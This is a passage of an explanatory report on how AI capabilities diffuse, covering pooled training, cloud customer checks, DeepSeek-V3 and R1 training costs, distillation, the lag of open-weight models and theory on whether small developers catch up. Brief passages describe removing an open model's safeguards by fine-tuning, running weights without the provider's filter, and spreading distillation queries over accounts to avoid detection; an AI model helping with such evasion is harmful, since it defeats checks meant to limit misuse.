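| INTELLECT-1 | November 2024 | 6 × 10^22 | about 8,000 |
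| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 4.8 × 10^23 | about 1,000 |

Training Covenant-72B took one and a half times as much compute as GPT-3, but only about 1/200 of 10^26 FLOP, the level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under. Compute grew eightfold in the roughly 16 months between the two pooled runs. That is just under fivefold a year, close to the growth rate of frontier runs, so this slim evidence suggests that the gap between pooled training and the frontier stayed about the same.

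Pooled training runs are hard to make much larger. Adding machines increases the amount of text processed between updates, and beyond some point the extra text improves the model less. Each participant also needs enough memory for a full copy of the model. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a 72-billion-parameter model needs about 1.2 terabytes, nearly twice what a server with eight H100s holds. Developers can split a copy across several machines, but those machines then need fast links to each other. People pooling their gaming computers could not have trained Covenant-72B this way.

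Reinforcement learning suits scattered hardware better than pretraining does, because machines can generate attempts at a task independently and send back only the text and its score. Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way in 2025. As developers shift compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, more of the work could move outside large data centres.

Pooling hardware helps the organiser conceal a training run, but it doesn't reduce the computing required. A run of 10^24 FLOP still takes about 694,000 H100-hours, and usually somewhat more because coordination is looser. About 320 H100s can finish such a run in three months. That is 40 eight-chip servers, and the organiser could rent each one from a different company.

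### What a cloud provider can check

A company that rents out chips knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. It can use this information to work out an upper limit on the customer's training compute, and it can cut the customer off. Large cloud companies also limit how many advanced chips a new account can use until staff approve more.

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that providers of very large amounts of compute adopt the "know your customer" checks that banks use, verifying who their customers are and reporting suspicious cases. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule for American cloud companies with foreign customers. It would also have required the companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. President Trump revoked the executive order behind that reporting requirement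 a year later, before the department had made the rule final.

Such checks work best on the largest runs. At October 2026 prices, a run of 10^26 FLOP requires a contract worth about $190 million for 25,000 chips, and no provider would sign one with a customer it didn't know. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes a thousand chips for a month and costs $1.9 million, so the customer looks much like an ordinary start-up. A run of 10^22 FLOP needs one server for about five weeks and costs around $19,000. If the compute needed for a capability falls 10-fold a year, a capability that now takes 10^24 FLOP will take 10^22 in two years, or in somewhat longer if the newest methods save less at small scale.

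The number of sellers weakens the checks further. EconoTimes' median advertised price for one type of chip covered 34 providers. If one provider turns a customer away, the customer can try another, and the strict provider loses the sale.

A provider usually doesn't know what its customer is training. Companies that rent out servers promise not to look at the data on them, and training a model to design toxins can produce the same pattern of chip use as training one to design medicines. An identity check can exclude a sanctioned firm or a known criminal, but someone with a clean record and an innocent description of the project will pass.

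Renting removes the physical evidence that made compute look easy to govern, because the data centre belongs to someone else and serves thousands of customers. It also matters for export controls, because a foreign company can rent chips that it is not allowed to buy.

Companies that sell access to a closed model have a stronger check on misuse than companies that rent out chips, because they can read requests and refuse them. A user who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented chips avoids that check. If the model is small enough to run on a home computer, there is no provider. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

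## Followers: cheap training, distillation and open-weight releases

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model that scored about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on standard tests, and reported that training it had cost $5.6 million. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics. These two models are the best-documented case of a follower catching up, so they are a good test of the third premise, that capability stays with those who have the compute. Other followers have spent far less than DeepSeek by training on a stronger model's answers, and anyone who downloads a finished model doesn't have to train one.

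### Where DeepSeek-V3's saving came from

V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the factor-of-six rule took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The run occupied 2,048 H800 chips for just under two months. (The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market.)

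Sanderson and colleagues compare V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse. Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours and DeepSeek 2.788 million, an 11-fold difference. Llama's training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or roughly 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour. DeepSeek got about the same amount of computation from each chip-hour, so nearly all of its saving came from needing fewer operations.

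V3 needed fewer operations mainly because of its mixture-of-experts design. Each expert layer has 256 sub-networks, or experts, and a token passes through only eight of them plus one that all tokens share. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper on the model's hardware, puts training at about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for a conventional 405-billion-parameter model.

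Such designs are hard to train because the model tends to favour a few experts, which overloads some chips while others wait. The usual remedy is to penalise uneven use during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on a different method. For each token, the model gives every expert i a score s_i, and the token goes to the eight experts with the highest values of

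s_i + b_i

After each training step, the program lowers b_i for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The adjustment changes which experts process each token but not how much weight each expert's output gets.

DeepSeek's other methods mostly kept its chips busy despite the slower links between them. It did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed of those operations, and kept 16 or 32 bits for the parts sensitive to rounding. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, cautions that 8-bit training gains less than a factor of two in practice, because only some of the numbers can be that short. In trials on two smaller models, using 8-bit numbers changed the loss by less than 0.25%. DeepSeek also arranged the work so that chips exchanged data while computing, and set aside 20 of the 132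 processing units on each chip for that traffic.

Epoch AI calculates that the run achieved around 23% of the chips' top 8-bit speed, equivalent to about 45% of their 16-bit speed, which is good but within the normal range for large runs. The 8-bit arithmetic probably did more to help restricted chips keep up with unrestricted ones than to give DeepSeek an advantage over Meta.

Some people doubted that a model as good as V3 could be trained with so little compute. Epoch AI points out that Llama 3 70B used about twice as much and scored much lower, but attributes this to V3's newer design. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checked the claim with standard scaling formulas, which predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported figure. GPT-4, a weaker model released 21 months earlier, used about six times as much compute as V3, according to an unconfirmed estimate.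 If that is right, the compute needed for a given level of performance fell at least 2.8-fold a year, so V3 was roughly on the existing trend.

### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek estimated V3's training cost by multiplying its chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek says the estimate excludes earlier research and trial runs on designs, algorithms and data. The estimate also excludes staff costs. The company trained V3 on its own cluster, and buying 2,048 chips would cost about $53 million at $26,000 each, Epoch AI's figure for an H100.

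SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion in total, nearly 300 times the published training cost. Those servers also ran experiments, trained other models and served users, so their total cost is a rough guide to what it took DeepSeek to become capable of the training run. The published cost is close to what a company that already had DeepSeek's methods, data and engineers would have paid to repeat the run on rented chips.

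The evidence that followers need fewer experiments than leaders is thin. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* adds two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, to its earlier estimate for OpenAI. Final runs were a minority of research compute spending at all three. MiniMax spent a larger share on them than OpenAI did, as one would expect if followers need fewer experiments, but Z.ai did not. Both Chinese companies do spend much less on compute in total. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much in 2025 as the two combined.

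### R1, s1 and the price of the last step

DeepSeek made R1 by adding reinforcement learning to the pretrained V3. In the first experiment, which produced a model called R1-Zero, the training program gave V3 problems with checkable answers and sampled 16 attempts at each. It rewarded correct answers and a prescribed format, then compared each attempt with the others on the same problem:

advantage of attempt i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

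Here r_i is the attempt's reward. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Older methods train a second network to estimate how well an attempt should do. This method uses the group average instead, which needs no training.

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek trained R1 in several further stages to fix this. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training took 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. That is about 5% of what V3 took and excludes preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

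The $294,000 was enough to add reasoning ability only because V3 already existed. DeepSeek had earlier tried the same kind of training on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but their answers became repetitive as they grew longer, and their AIME scores hardly improved. The method started to work when the company moved to larger models.

An academic project took this much further in early 2025. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) began with 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning and answer for each. They removed badly formatted questions and those that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models could already solve, then picked 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long reasoning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on these examples. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes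 on 16 H100s, which is about seven chip-hours, or about $14 at $2 per chip-hour.

When running the model, they also used a program to keep it from ending its reasoning too early. The program replaced the stop marker with the word "Wait", which often led the model to find a mistake.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the starting model | 26.7% | 49.0% |
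| s1 without the "Wait" trick | 50.0% | 56.6% |
| s1 | 56.7% | 59.6% |
| 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 74.4% | 77.3% |

AIME has only 30 problems, so the trick's gain there means just two more correct answers. The improvement over the starting model is large enough to take seriously, though s1 remained well behind o1.

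Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. For a 32-billion-parameter model, that takes about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 350,000 times the compute of the s1 fine-tuning run. Renting the chips at $2 per chip-hour would cost nearly $5 million. The $14 cost of the s1 run also excludes the 59,000 queries to Gemini and the work of choosing the examples. Choosing 1,000 examples at random, or only for diversity or length, lowered the AIME score by about 30 points on average.

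The model improved even though only 53.6% of the answers in its training set were correct. It can't have learned much mathematics from a thousand examples with that many errors. More likely it learned to reason at length and check its work, using knowledge from pretraining. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar claim about reinforcement learning, describing it in the title as "Sparse Policy Selection, Not Capability Learning". The paper also lists the costs of other small projects, including DeepScaleR, which spent about $4,500 on reinforcement learning. DeepScaleR started with a small model that Alibaba had pretrained and DeepSeek had then trained further by distillation from R1, so the $4,500 covered only the last and smallest of three stages of training.

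### How distillation works

The s1 project is an example of distillation, which has four steps:

1. The developer collects questions or tasks in the area where the weaker "student" model should improve.
2. A stronger "teacher" model answers them, preferably with its reasoning written out.
3. The developer checks the answers against known solutions, or has another model grade them, and throws out the bad ones.
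4. The student trains on the remaining text by predicting each next token, exactly as in pretraining.

Someone who owns the teacher can also train the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the text alone, but a customer who queries a closed model usually gets only the text.

Distillation takes little compute because the student doesn't have to find good solutions by trial and error. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million attempts at problems, many of which failed, whereas a student is trained only on the successes. A former Alibaba engineer, quoted in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), described the attraction as getting repeated use from one expensive query, since a team can keep a good answer and train many models on it.

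DeepSeek trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and another on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by a version of R1. The second, distilled copy did much better on every test. The examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek trained on them two or three times, which took around 2 × 10^21 FLOP. At 40% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, that costs about $3,000. Creating the examples cost another $10,000 or so.

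| Step | Chip-hours | Rent at $2 an hour | What the developer must already have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training DeepSeek-V3 | 2.788 million | $5.6 million | Methods, data and experienced engineers |
| Turning V3 into R1 | 147,000 | $294,000 | V3 |
| Distilling R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model | about 1,500 (estimated) | about $3,000 | Qwen2.5-32B and R1's answers |
| Fine-tuning s1 | 7 | $14 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Gemini's answers |

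Each row depends on someone having paid for an earlier, more expensive step. DeepSeek also used outputs from an early R1-series model to teach the released version of V3 to reason, and V3's $5.6 million doesn't include the cost of training that model.

Distillation transfers some abilities better than others. A 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model distilled from R1 closed 86% of the gap between Alibaba's own chat version of that model and R1 in competition mathematics, but only 58% in PhD-level science. A likely reason is that science questions depend more on knowing facts, and a small model can store fewer of them. A few hundred thousand examples also can't cover everything the teacher knows, so the student improves most at the kinds of task the developer chose to include.

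A follower that relies on distillation also has to wait for someone else to build a better teacher model. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond what models can already do may still require stronger pretrained models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who trained a Qwen model on about 5,000 answers from o1, warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

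### The dispute over Chinese distillation

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models.

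The AsiaOne article reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one of them, from April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In another, from February 2026, the delivery company Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents. The documents show that the practice is widespread, but not how much of the best Chinese models' ability comes from it. They also show that the Chinese government encourages distillation in general, partly to make AI cheaper for manufacturers.

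Informed sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has an interest in its own answer, and neither has published figures that outsiders could check.

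DeepSeek's case is the best documented. OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected in January 2025 that R1 had learned from their models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek told its paper's reviewers that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but conceded that V3's web data contained many answers generated by those models. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, couldn't rule out copying but thought other groups' replications had shown it was unnecessary.

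DeepSeek also applied its method to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that Alibaba had released before o1 existed, so the model's training data could not have included o1's reasoning. The resulting model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. So a developer can produce reasoning ability without distilling a reasoning model. The R1 evidence can't show whether the leading Chinese developers of 2026 did so.

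American companies would find it difficult to stop distillation entirely. At $10 per million tokens, a dataset as large as R1's 800,000 examples would cost about $43,000, and a buyer could spread the queries over many accounts so that they looked like ordinary business use. A provider can close an account once it notices the distillation, but the buyer keeps the answers. Borrowing also happens in the other direction, with prominent US developers building products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026).

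### How far open models lag behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026) gives a simple measure of the gap between open and closed models. For each major open model, Raschka measured the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score and the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale.

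| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December no open model had beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro, so capabilities slightly beyond its level were still unavailable in an open model and the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model, so the lag at release is the shortest wait for any capability.

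The short lag also limits how much distillation can explain. V3's pretraining alone took 55 days, so Moonshot had almost certainly finished pretraining its model, or was well into it, before it could query Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's answers could have helped only with the later stages of training, though older American models could have contributed earlier. Since those later stages now account for much of a model's ability, the US official could still be right about the gap. But a company needs considerable compute and skill of its own to pretrain a strong model that distillation can then improve.

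Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open-source AI, measured the gap by the length of task that models can handle. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours a human expert would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. In Mozilla's fit, closed models' horizons are 1.74 times as long as open models' and double every 5.5 months, which gives

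lag = 5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

In the same fit, open models' horizons double every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones within a year. That seems unlikely, and suggests that the fitted rates are based on a small number of models. The estimate of the current gap is more believable, partly because Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which Mozilla also cites, gives an average lag of about four months.

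Smaller models trail further behind, by up to a year in Epoch AI's comparison of models that fit on one consumer graphics card. Such a card can hold a 32-billion-parameter model, which needs about 16 gigabytes of memory if each parameter takes 4 bits. In Mozilla's September 2026 figures, the best model that runs on a single server scored 10 points below the overall leader on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, and the best that runs on a single chip scored 23 points below.

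### Why the real gap may be larger

These lags are measured by test scores, which a follower can improve faster than its general ability. A company that distils a stronger model, for example, will naturally ask it for the sort of answers that score well on popular tests. Test questions that leak into the training data can also raise scores. DeepSeek removed about six million texts from its mathematics data because they overlapped with test questions, but acknowledged that its filter couldn't catch paraphrases and that older benchmarks might be contaminated.

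Mozilla's comparison of individual skills fits this explanation. Moonshot's Kimi K3 nearly tied with the best closed model on a test of work in a computer terminal, 88.3 to 88.8. On an expert-graded test of professional work, it trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. The gap was wider for finding several facts in a very long text, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41%. Companies ran most of these tests on their own models, so small differences mean little.

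Raschka adds that companies may have reached a given score earlier with private models. Anthropic's strongest model in November 2026, for instance, was unreleased. The release date is the right starting point for assessing misuse by the public, because outsiders can't use a private model. But for a government that wants to know how long it has to prepare, the interval starts when the developer first has the capability, so it is longer than the published lag. The government can use that extra time only if the developer tells it about the capability.

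The gap in ability can also widen while the lag in time stays constant, because three months' delay represents a bigger difference if closed models are improving faster than before.

For some harmful purposes, though, open models' lag behind closed ones matters less, because a criminal may get more help from an open model that is three months behind than from a closed one whose provider blocks the request.

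### What remains of the barrier after a release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can use the model without spending the millions or billions of dollars it took to train. They still have to pay to run or adapt it, and the first obstacle is memory. A mixture-of-experts model does little arithmetic per token, but the computer still has to store all the experts. DeepSeek's instructions describe running R1 on 16 H800s. Renting 16 H100s, which are similar chips, cost about $44 an hour in October 2026.

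People have found cheaper ways to run these models. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* describes software that runs the full V3 at nearly 20 tokens a second on a server with one consumer graphics card, costing about $10,000 in total. R1 is the same size, so it could run on the same machine. At that speed, an answer of about 5,400 tokens, the average length in DeepSeek's training set, would take about four and a half minutes. That is slow for a business but fast enough for a patient individual with a few hard questions. An operation that needs thousands of answers an hour still requires a data centre or a large budget for renting hardware.

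The newest open models are larger. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up about 550 gigabytes at 4 bits each. They fit on one server with eight H100s, which rents for about $22 an hour. Compressing the parameters this much usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

Running a model also takes some skill. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, and 23% named deployment and hosting. These are obstacles for a company that wants a reliable service. Someone using a model privately can tolerate crashes and delays, or rent access from a cloud company that has already set the model up.

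Adapting a model costs more than running it, but far less than training one from scratch. Retraining all of R1's parameters, at the usual 16 bytes of memory each, requires about 17 eight-chip servers, or roughly $9,000 a day at October's price. A common shortcut is to freeze the original parameters and train a small set of added ones, which cuts the memory needed several-fold. The s1 run usefully changed the behaviour of a 32-billion-parameter model in less than an hour on two servers.

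The same methods can remove safeguards. DeepSeek warns in its paper that users could compromise a public model's built-in protections by fine-tuning it. The company's own service also uses an external filter to check conversations for dangerous content, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it. R1's safety scores were only moderate without the filter.

A developer can't take a release back either. If researchers discover a dangerous ability in an open model months after its release, the developer can remove the official copy, but everyone who has downloaded the model can keep using it. Users had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times by September 2025.

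The third premise therefore fails for any capability that a developer releases openly. Very few users of an open model could have trained it, and without the release most would have to pay for a closed model or settle for a weaker one. The general public's access to recent capabilities depends on a small number of companies, such as Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Amazon, that can afford the pretraining and choose to give away the result. Chip restrictions or a change in business plans could reduce what these companies release, but neither would affect the models already in circulation.

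## Theory: do small developers catch up, and does it matter if they do?

Someone who can't count on an open-weight release has to wait until training their own model becomes affordable. Several theoretical papers examine how long that wait is and whether the leading developers' advantage still matters by then. Their conclusions depend on how they measure performance and on whether a harm requires a fixed level of ability or an advantage over a defender.

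### Why leaders reach new capabilities first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions. An investment of i dollars buys b operations, and those operations produce performance p, such as a score on a test set:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h depends on chip prices and f_a on algorithms. When chips get cheaper or algorithms improve, the whole curve of performance against investment shifts. This causes both the access effect (a given level of performance costs less) and the performance effect (a given budget buys more performance), so the same improvements that help small developers catch up with an old model also help the leader build a better new one.

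Their example has a leading company with a large budget, a firm with a moderate budget that isn't trying to reach the frontier, and an individual. A capability X appears only above a level of performance that nobody can reach at first. One round of efficiency gains brings X within the leading company's reach, a second brings it within the firm's, and a third within the individual's. By then the leading company's models are far beyond X. They reach X in this order because everyone in the example has the same chips and methods at any given date, so a larger budget produces better performance.

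If each dollar becomes g times as productive every year and budgets stay constant, the follower's wait is

wait in years = ln(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ ln(g)

When g is 4, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget reaches a given capability 1.7 years after the leader, and one with a thousandth reaches it five years after. The delay is the same for easy and hard capabilities.

Pilz and colleagues then relax their assumptions that budgets stay constant and that all developers have the same methods and chips. Leading companies have raised their budgets much faster than anyone else and become reluctant to publish what they discover, and some design their own hardware. All of this lengthens the wait for other developers. But the model also assumes that people can use only the AI systems they train themselves. If a leading company releases its weights or someone steals them,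 the wait ends at once.

The model also applies only if compute is the main determinant of capability, which may not be true for some dangers. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a three-thousandth of GPT-3's compute. A specialised biological model trained with that much compute could give its developer a dangerous capability before any large company had encountered it. A leading company can also have a capability without knowing it. Pilz and colleagues warn that some dangers may become apparent only after a model is widely available, when the leader has already lost its head start.

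### How fast costs fall, and why leaders keep spending

GPT-3 is an example of the access effect. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained a total of 56 models with more compute than GPT-3.

The best-known projection comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, estimated that the cost of training a model at any fixed level of capability falls roughly 1,000-fold in five years. He assumed that better algorithms halve the compute needed every 8.4 months and that chip performance per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. Over five years that gives

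2^(60/8.4) × 2^(5/2.1) ≈ 141 × 5.2 ≈ 740

which he rounded up. Algorithms account for most of it, so even a developer who never got better chips would see costs fall 141-fold. The inputs are uncertain. With the slow end of his 95% interval for both rates, the fall is only about 80-fold, and with the fast end it is about 22,000-fold.

Scharre put the cost of a GPT-4-level model at $50 million in 2022, $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026. The 2024 figure is close to the reported $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3, which came out at the end of that year and is better than GPT-4. If anything, the projected fall now looks too slow for followers who can learn from the leaders' models. If the compute they need falls about 10-fold a year, as more recent estimates suggest, and chips improve at the rate Scharre assumed, their costs would fall 1,000-fold in about two years and seven months.

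The projection assumes that new methods and chips remain widely available. Scharre also expects wealthy developers to keep a relative lead if they continue training larger models, and so far they have.

Epoch AI argued that cheaper training makes leading developers spend more, though many commentators predicted after DeepSeek's success that companies would need fewer chips. Epoch gave two reasons. A more efficient method raises the performance a company can expect from a very large run, which makes the run a better investment. And as AI becomes cheaper and better, customers use it in place of other things they pay for, especially human labour. Spending on AI compute rose more than 1,000-fold while algorithms improved quickly. That doesn't prove that efficiency caused the rise, but it shows that efficiency doesn't always reduce spending.

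Others made the same forecast by citing the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a fuel more efficiently can increase total consumption. Epoch AI thinks the comparison is misleading, because in modern energy markets efficiency usually reduces consumption. The effect of efficiency depends on whether buyers have more uses for the product once it gets cheaper. Spending on computers grew to about 1% of American GDP by 2000 and then shrank relative to the economy, probably because most people who wanted a computer had one. AI spending could shrink in the same way if models stop improving at roughly the level of a good chatbot. If AI can do most human work, spending on it could grow far more, since wages make up about 60% of American GDP and computing hardware about 0.6%.

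Many efficiency gains help the leader as well as the follower. DeepSeek's changes to V3's design, for example, should also improve the largest models. Epoch AI classes distillation, by contrast, as mainly widening access, so a follower who catches up by distillation produces less that the leader can use.

### A growing compute gap and a shrinking loss gap

If leading developers keep raising their budgets, the compute gap between them and small developers grows every year. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that the performance gap will shrink anyway. The paper uses "meek" for models trained on a small, constant budget.

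The argument uses the scaling law for loss, in which each extra unit of compute helps less than the one before. Both developers benefit from better chips and algorithms, which multiply effective compute by g_s a year. The leader also multiplies its spending by g_i a year. Starting from the same compute C₀, the gap after t years is

loss gap = A × (g_s^t × C₀)^(−α) − A × ((g_s × g_i)^t × C₀)^(−α)

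A and α are constants from the scaling law. Each term is the part of a developer's loss that more compute could still remove. Take A = 1, C₀ = 1, shared growth of 4-fold a year, extra growth of 3-fold for the leader and α = 0.15. After two years, the follower has 4² = 16 units of compute and the leader has 12² = 144, so the gap is

16^(−0.15) − 144^(−0.15) ≈ 0.660 − 0.475 ≈ 0.19

| Year | Follower's removable loss | Leader's removable loss | Loss gap | Leader's compute as a multiple of the follower's |
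|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.660 | 0.475 | 0.19 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.354 | 0.155 | 0.20 | 243 |
| 15 | 0.044 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 14 million |

The gap rises at first because the leader's loss falls faster. Then the leader has little loss left to remove, while the follower still has plenty. The peak comes at

t = ln(ln(g_s × g_i) ÷ ln(g_s)) ÷ (α × ln(g_i))

which is about 3.5 years here, with a gap of 0.21. The starting budget doesn't appear in the formula. Gundlach and colleagues use slightly different growth rates, for which the peak comes a little over three years after the small budget was enough for a leading model. The exponent matters a great deal. With the value from OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, 0.057, they find that the peak takes about ten years.

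A developer with a fixed budget can get closer to the leader in loss while falling further behind in time. In the example, the follower at year 5 has the effective compute that the leader had at about year 2.8, so it is 2.2 years behind. At year 15 it is 6.6 years behind, even though the loss gap has nearly closed. The delay grows because the leader's effective compute rises 12-fold a year and the follower's only 4-fold.

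A gap of 0.04 may not be negligible either. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell, with 95% confidence, which of two models predicts it better. For a gap of 0.04, their formula gives about 66 tokens, or a few sentences. On OpenAI's test of loss, described earlier, the gap between GPT-4 and a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics is only about 0.15.

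Small differences in accuracy also add up over long tasks. Gundlach and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve from loss to scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and then assume that a task requires several correct answers in a row. The more steps the task has, the longer the leader's advantage lasts. For example, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred-step task 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time completes it 13% of the time. If an attack requires a long chain of correct steps, a follower will take longer to become capable of it than the follower's score on single questions suggests.

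Gundlach and colleagues also looked for convergence in real data, but call the evidence inconclusive. Among commercial models, the best one priced at 50 cents to a dollar per million tokens had come very close to the best overall by 2025. This fits their separate model of inference, in which a user with a fixed budget catches up much faster than a developer does. But when they grouped models by size, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing.

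They are also unsure whether the argument covers reinforcement learning and synthetic data. A model trained to predict a fixed body of human text eventually has nothing more to learn from it, but a model that learns from its own attempts can go beyond human text, so its developer may not face the same limit. This would be a large exception, because so much progress now comes from these methods.

### Which measures of performance converge

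A follow-up by an overlapping team replaces loss with any measure of performance. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, consider a measure P(C) that varies smoothly with effective compute C and never falls as C increases. They call it meek if, for any growth rates b > a > 1 and any starting compute C₀,

P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

By some measures, a developer whose compute grows more slowly ends up with practically the same performance as one whose compute grows faster. The paper calls all other measures "mighty".

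Their main theorem is that any measure with an upper limit is meek. Both developers' compute grows without limit, so both scores approach the same ceiling and the difference between them shrinks to zero. A percentage score on any fixed test has a ceiling of 100%, so followers eventually catch up on it.

For measures with no ceiling, the boundary between meek and mighty is log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. A measure P(C) is meek if P(C) ÷ log log C tends to zero and mighty otherwise, provided the slope of P against log log C moves in one direction in the long run. If P(C) = log C, the gap between the developers is t × log(b/a), which grows every year. If P(C) = log log C, the gap approaches a constant, log(log b ÷ log a). The gap disappears only for measures that grow more slowly than log log C, and very few useful measures grow that slowly.

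The same leader and follower as before give these gaps:

| Measure | Gap at year 2 | Gap at year 5 | Gap at year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| log log C | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| log C | 2.2 | 5.5 | 16.5 |
| C^0.15, roughly the length of task a model can finish | 0.6 | 3.6 | 245 |

The loss and task-length rows describe the same two models. If a model fails each step of a task with probability ε, it finishes tasks of about 0.69 ÷ ε steps half the time. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises a test score by less than one point, but it increases the length of task the model can finish half the time from about 69 steps to 690. Error rates fall as a power of compute, so task length rises as a power of compute, without an upper limit.

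Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with METR's time horizons, in what they present as a stylised sketch rather than a forecast. They assume that the frontier's horizon doubles every seven months and that a follower moves along the same path from GPT-4 onwards at about 55% of the speed. The gap between their horizons grows indefinitely, but the gap in their success rates on four-minute, one-hour or four-hour tasks grows and then disappears. With the constants they chose, the follower reaches a one-hour horizon about 1.6 years after the frontier does, and a four-hour horizon about 2.6 years after.

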